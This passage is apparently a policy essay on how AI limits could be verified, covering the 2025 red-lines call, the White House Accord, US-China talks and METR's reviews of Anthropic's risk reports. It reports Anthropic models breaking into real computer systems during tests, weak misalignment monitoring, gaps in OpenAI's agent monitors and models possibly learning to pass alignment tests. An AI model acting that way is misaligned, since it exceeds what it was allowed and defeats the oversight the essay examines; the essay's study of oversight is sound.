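In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and several researchers from leading AI companies, issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. Their suggestions included bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves without human permission.

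Governments have reached no such agreement, with less than four weeks left. The closest to a worldwide text came from a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed "secure, trustworthy and robust AI". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) notes that the declaration contained no concrete commitments. The G20 countries have since moved further from red lines by endorsing the Carolina Principles, a non-binding American text that encourages governments not to create new AI regulators.

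A red line is easier to explain to voters than a limit stated in FLOP, but it is usually harder to verify. For example, to check that AI does not control a country's nuclear weapons, inspectors would have to examine some of that country's most secret software.

Some specialists are working on these problems unofficially. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals that grew out of a US–China dialogue running since 2019. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang would ban autonomous attacks on those systems and set up a military hotline for AI incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Jiang also wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control"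 jointly, so that they do not use the phrase for different practices. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

Panda and McKeon propose an "expert verification exchange". They think people working on AI verification are doing valuable technical work but need help from nuclear specialists to turn it into diplomatic agreements and lasting institutions. Such an exchange would need far less political support than a treaty. It would not limit or inspect anything, but it could be useful preparation, as the American seismologists' work in Kazakhstan was.

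### What six American companies signed

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

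The companies promised four layers of oversight. They will monitor their models for dangerous abilities and for signs that the models might break into other computer systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator will check it again, and an independent board committee will receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method.

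The White House announced deadlines on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist.

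Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is not legally enforceable, although governments could later turn its measures into law. It may improve safety inside the six companies, but it is not arms control. No Chinese developer signed it, and it gives neither China nor the United States a way to check the other's companies.

### Britain's proposed compact

The British government hopes to involve more countries. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office set out Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue as president of the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and the beneficial use of AI.

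"Independent checks" could mean anything from an auditor hired by the company to a foreign inspector in its data centre. Only the foreign inspector would let other countries gather evidence for themselves. The G20 works by consensus, and its members have just backed light regulation, so Britain will probably find it easier to get agreement on auditors hired by companies.

### Where the US–China talks stand

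Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials discussed AI during their regular trade negotiations in September 2026. At a summit in Washington that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

The usual model for such a channel is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987. They operate around the clock and carry the notifications that arms control agreements require. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, sees merit in copying them but notes that AI differs greatly because private companies control the most advanced systems, whereas in the nuclear case the government sending the message was responsible for the weapons and knew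 what it had done with them.

If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's computers, officials in Beijing could use the channel to ask whether this was an attack. Officials in Washington would then have to ask the AI company, which might not have noticed the break-in. Al-Sayed says that some recent break-ins came to light only because the companies responsible reported them. Beijing might doubt even a truthful answer. When Russia told the United States under New START that it had moved a missile, American inspectors could look for that missile's number, but China would have no comparable way to confirm that an intrusion was an accident.

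The two governments also have to decide what the channel is for. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer at each end.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This seems broader than the 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. In its more cautious account, the Chinese foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not mention specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's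 *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Neither has said what counts as a major operation. If an officer approves a list of 500 targets chosen by an AI system, the two governments might disagree about whether a human was involved.

The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would be on 27 November, with Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng in charge. Neither side appears to have announced a result by 5 December. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries' data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes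 him more willing to talk about AI, but that an arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

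## Can independent groups check AI companies and governments?

Independent groups already do most of the kinds of work on AI that private groups have done on nuclear weapons and landmines. Some campaign, some grade companies on their promises, some look for data centres in satellite images, and a few examine AI models and internal company records. Those with inside access learn the most, but they need permission from the companies they are checking. No group has comparable access to a government's secret AI work.

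| Function | Nuclear or landmine example | AI counterpart | Access | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning | ICAN | Stop Killer Robots, ControlAI | None needed | Grants and donations |
| Tracking promises | Landmine Monitor | Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index | Public documents and voluntary questionnaires | Donations |
| Looking from a distance | The researchers who found China's silos | Epoch AI | Satellite images and building permits | Mostly grants, some work for AI companies |
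| Checking on the spot | The seismic stations in Kazakhstan | METR, Accenture | Whatever the company allows | Donations for METR, company money for Accenture |

### Campaigners at the UN

Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of non-governmental groups that has campaigned since 2013 for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Mary Wareham of the Landmine Monitor was its first coordinator. Like ICAN, the coalition lobbies diplomats and tracks which governments support a treaty.

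Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) asked governments to open treaty negotiations that November at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour by September. Of these, 70 belong to the convention, about 55 per cent of its 128 members, but a majority is not enough because the convention works by consensus.

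The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Stop Killer Robots called this a "watered-down mandate". Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

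ICAN's allies escaped a similar deadlock by taking the nuclear ban to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Mines Action Canada, a disarmament group, recommends an equally open process for autonomous weapons. The proposal would probably get enough votes. The Assembly's first resolution on these weapons won 164 votes in 2023, and support has since slipped slightly, to 161 and then 156. But voting for a resolution is easier than negotiating a treaty, and the countries most likely to use the weapons could stay away, as the nuclear powers did.

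A private group would find it hard to check compliance with such a treaty. Someone who digs up a landmine can identify it, but a drone may look the same whether a person or a program chooses its targets, and a software update can change which of them does.

Campaigns against superintelligence are newer than those against nuclear weapons. By December 2025, the London-based group ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to support binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. Like ICAN's parliamentary pledge, this count measures support for rules rather than compliance with them.

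### Grading companies on their promises

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement against superintelligence, also publishes the AI Safety Index. Its staff gather public documents and send companies a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts awards the grades. In the December 2025 edition, the panel graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, and five companies got a D or worse. Much of the institute's money came from a cryptocurrency donation by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, so it doesn't need the companies' goodwill. But it campaigns against the companies it grades, so the indicators are worth reading as well as the grades.

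In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues scored 16 companies on voluntary promises made to the White House in 2023. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of such protection. A company with excellent security might sensibly say little about it, so the scores partly measure openness.

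Independent groups can check whether and when a company publishes something it promised to publish. Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 and published the accompanying safety document on 16 April, 22 days later. The campaign group PauseAI organised a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at a summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments. Both sides could agree on the dates but not on whether an experimental release counted, which left more room for argument than there had been over Turkmenistan's surplus mines.

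### Watching data centres from above

Epoch AI finds large data centres in satellite images and reads the permits and company statements about them. Its analysts count the cooling units, estimate how much heat the units can remove, and use that to work out the chips' power use. The sites they have found hold about 15 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips.

A power estimate puts a rough ceiling on training. At the ratio used earlier, a site drawing 100 megawatts could run about 100,000 H100s. If developers use 40 per cent of their capacity, in a year the chips could perform

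100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31,500,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Newer chips do more work per watt, so the ceiling on the site's computing work could be two or three times too low if the analysts guess the wrong chip model. The operator may also have used the site all year to answer customers' questions.

The best example of outsiders catching a discrepancy at a data centre came from people worried about air pollution. In 2025 the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of the 35 gas turbines at Elon Musk's xAI data centre were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, flew over with a thermal camera that April and found 33 of them giving off heat. The company said the turbines were temporary and did not yet need a permit. In July the county issued a permit for 15 turbines.

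The charity didn't need permission to take the pictures, and it could compare them with an official statement. A thermal camera would have been much less useful for checking what the chips inside were doing.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models and reviews companies' safety claims. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October 2026, describes gaps in the system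 OpenAI had been using to monitor its agents.

Its reviews of Anthropic show most clearly what an outsider can add. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models the company had by 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. One chapter is about misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from most remaining problems. It rated the risk of catastrophe "low", up from "very low" in February.

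Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR. They read only the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

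The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, with no way of knowing it. The reviewers could warn readers that the withheld examples made the monitoring look weaker, but they could not share the examples.

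Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. That is to Anthropic's credit, although reviewers who know about a veto may soften their criticism.

In May, METR (2026) found more basic faults in Anthropic's February report on the risk that AI would automate research. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey in which it counted one missing answer as a "no", and METR thought the sample was too small. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

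For the next, deeper review, METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A companion study estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

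METR's main reason in October for thinking the models safe was that they were not capable enough to be very dangerous, but in November it reported that their capabilities were growing twice as fast.

Anthropic removed a good deal from the November study, including details that would have let METR give more precise estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is hard to dismiss, because a faster race is one of the dangers METR was measuring.

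Preparing for outside reviewers can also make a company examine itself more closely. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

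### Access that a company can withdraw

In October Anthropic offered METR better terms. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They may not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can insist on narrow redactions, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with one. Other evaluators have less favourable terms. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

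The American inspectors at Votkinsk had a treaty right to be there, though they had to stay outside the plant. METR's six evaluators work inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job.

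The obvious remedy is a legal right of access. The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose AI model, and the Commission can demand access to the source code for them. A company could not exclude these experts as easily as it could exclude METR. But they would answer to the Commission, so the law would also have to specify what they may tell the public.

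Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that publication matters even if the evaluators are excellent. An accountant can give a one-page opinion because the profession has agreed on how to audit accounts. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the risk that people lose control of an AI system, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them. Other researchers therefore need to see the evidence and argue about it. If Cotra is right, a confidential audit with a published verdict would be a poor substitute for publishing the evidence, at least for now.

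Confidentiality is easier to justify when evidence could help criminals or spies, but an evaluator that holds such evidence also becomes a target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models. In May, others tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near misses. Evaluators can also cause problems themselves. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner, after a configuration error connected the models to the open internet.

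### Who pays, and who knows whom

Anthropic is paying the consulting company Accenture to evaluate its models. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Money is therefore available, but it comes from the company under review. Accenture also makes money by installing AI for businesses and governments, which gives it a reason not to frighten them.

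Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things evaluators need, and would rule out anyone who owns shares in the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The White House Accord has the same weakness, since each company hires its own auditor.

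METR avoids taking fees from AI companies, but it has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of those companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. That may be true, but its reviews of Anthropic don't appear to favour the company. A rule that excluded everyone with friends in the industry would also exclude many of the people who can understand a training run. Evaluators could at least publish their ties and keep people with close ties to a company off reviews of that company.

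OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to most of the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only when OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024. Epoch AI apologised for not having been more open.

Pooled funding would make evaluators less financially dependent on the individual companies they judge. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to inspect auditors and financed it with a levy on listed companies, none of which can choose its inspector. If AI evaluators cost as much as the 100 well-paid inspectors considered earlier, a levy would cost each of the six companies that signed the accord about $8 million a year. Pooling the money would change little unless someone other than those companies appointed the evaluators.

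### Employees who speak up

Employees can tell outside evaluators about things they didn't think to ask about, but doing so carries considerable risks. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and publicly criticised the company's safety culture. The blogger thezvi notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers the same week. Colleagues who were thinking of speaking up will have noticed the dismissals, though these don't prove retaliation.

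American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but training a dangerous AI model may not be illegal. A California law that took effect in January 2026 goes further by protecting employees who report a substantial danger of catastrophe, even if no law has been broken. It mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed the same danger might have no protection under it.

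A better law would cover all staff and contractors, cancel any contract that forbids such reports, and name evaluators as people employees may safely talk to. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with their staff. This would help less than a better law, but it would let employees answer questions without having to volunteer an accusation.

### China, the military and harms nobody sees

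All four companies in METR's pilot were American. The AI Safety Index grades Chinese developers, but largely on what they publish. But many Chinese companies release their model weights, so anyone with enough chips can test the models without asking permission. METR has tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba this way. Such tests can't show how a company trained a model or what it has kept back.

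Military programmes are harder still to check. Even METR's new terms exclude customer data, so its staff could know Anthropic's models well and still not learn how an army was using them. Campaigners who study autonomous weapons have to rely on wreckage, leaks, manufacturers' brochures and interviews near the front.

Minefields also produce victims whom researchers can meet. Some AI harms have identifiable victims too, such as the owners of the systems that Anthropic's models broke into, but others leave no trace outside the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that the public learned of because Anthropic disclosed it. Outside observers could not have seen that the filters were off, even with satellite imagery.

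### What an AI counterpart to the Landmine Monitor could report

An annual monitor could cover a fair amount without privileged access, new laws or anyone's consent. Most of the material is already public, though scattered.

| Subject | What to record each year | Public sources | A sample entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | What each company promised, changed or missed | Safety policies, archived web pages, release dates | Google's safety document came 22 days after the model |
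| Outside reviews | What reviewers saw, who paid, who could veto | Reviewers' statements about their access | METR's October review used one internal document, and Anthropic had a veto |
| Data centres | Owner, power and likely number of chips | Satellite and thermal images, permits | 33 turbines running in Memphis, against 15 claimed |
| Incidents | Who found them, and how soon the public knew | Company reports, victims, court records | A break-in of January 2026 became public in September |
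| Whistleblowers | Legal protection, known disputes | Laws, lawsuits, leaked or published contracts | California's law covers mainly safety staff |
| Governments | Votes, laws, stated limits on military AI | UN records, parliaments, budgets | 156 states voted for the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons |

Like the Landmine Monitor, the researchers could write to those they accuse before publishing and post any replies that arrive late. They would need people in China who could safely read company filings and local planning notices. Campaigners could contribute, as long as someone else made the final decision on the ratings.

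The monitor would have a less stable standard than a treaty, because AI companies write their own safety policies and can revise them, while no single country can rewrite the landmine convention. Anthropic's August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since February. The change may have been sensible, but a monitor would have to keep every old version, record what changed and when, and judge each company by the rule in force at the time.

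The monitor would also need at least three ratings: kept, broken and unknown. "Unknown" would apply to the security of most companies' model weights, the abilities of models they have not released, and nearly everything military. Counting silence as failure would repeat the weakness of the 2025 scores, while leaving out silent companies would give them a reason to publish less. The simplest solution is to print the number of unknowns beside each company's name and compare it with the previous year's.
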